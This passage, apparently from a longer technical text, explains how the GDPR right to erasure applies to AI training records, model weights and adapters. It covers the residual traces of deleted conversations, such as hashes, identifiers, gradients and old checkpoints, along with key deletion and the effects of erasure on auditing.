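Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand that an organization erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent and the organization has no other legal basis for using the data. But Article 7 requires an organization that relies on consent to be able to prove it. A detailed trace helps with the proof but adds to what the organization may have to erase. Article 17 has exceptions, including for legal obligations and legal claims, which may justify keeping a minimal record but hardly a full archive of conversations.

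Whether the right extends to a model's weights depends on whether the model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, advised them to treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in its training set, directly or through queries, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model on data unlawfully, regulators may order the developer to erase the data or even the model. A private adapter stored under someone's account would be hard to call anonymous, but it is also the easiest kind of model to erase.

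Erasing the text of a conversation can leave several other traces of it:

- **Hashes.** A short message such as "too long" is easy to guess from its hash unless the row also included a secret random number. If it did, the developer can delete the row and the number but keep the hash, so the hash chain or tree still checks out.
- **Identifiers.** Abdullah X's replay keeps deleted examples' identifiers to mark their places, and warns that an identifier containing personal details may conflict with a deletion policy. Pseudonyms made with a secret key reduce the risk.
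- **Gradients.** In the earlier example of a layer with inputs (1, 2), the first text token's gradient had the rows (0.5, 1) and (−1, −2). Both are multiples of the input, so the gradient reveals the input up to its scale. Adding many text tokens together and compressing the result hides more, but someone with the model and the compression matrices can still test guesses.
- **Old checkpoints.** In Schelter's recommender, comparing the old model with one recomputed after the deletion reveals exactly which items the deleted user had interacted with, because only those items' similarities change.

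If a developer encrypts each user's history, adapter and gradient sketches with a separate key, deleting that key makes every copy unreadable, including backups, but does not affect shared weights. Blockchains have a similar conflict between permanent records and erasure. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French regulator CNIL wrote that deleting the secret key behind a keyed hash prevents anyone from verifying what the hash represented. CNIL said such measures move closer to the effects of erasure, but left open whether they fully satisfy the law.

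Deleting the text and the secret number also destroys evidence that the user might want, because nobody can then use the hash to show that a certain conversation was in the log. An auditor can still repeat the replay from the clean checkpoint and confirm that it leads to the new model, because the replay uses blank examples in place of the deleted ones. But the auditor can no longer rerun the original steps to check what the old model learned from.
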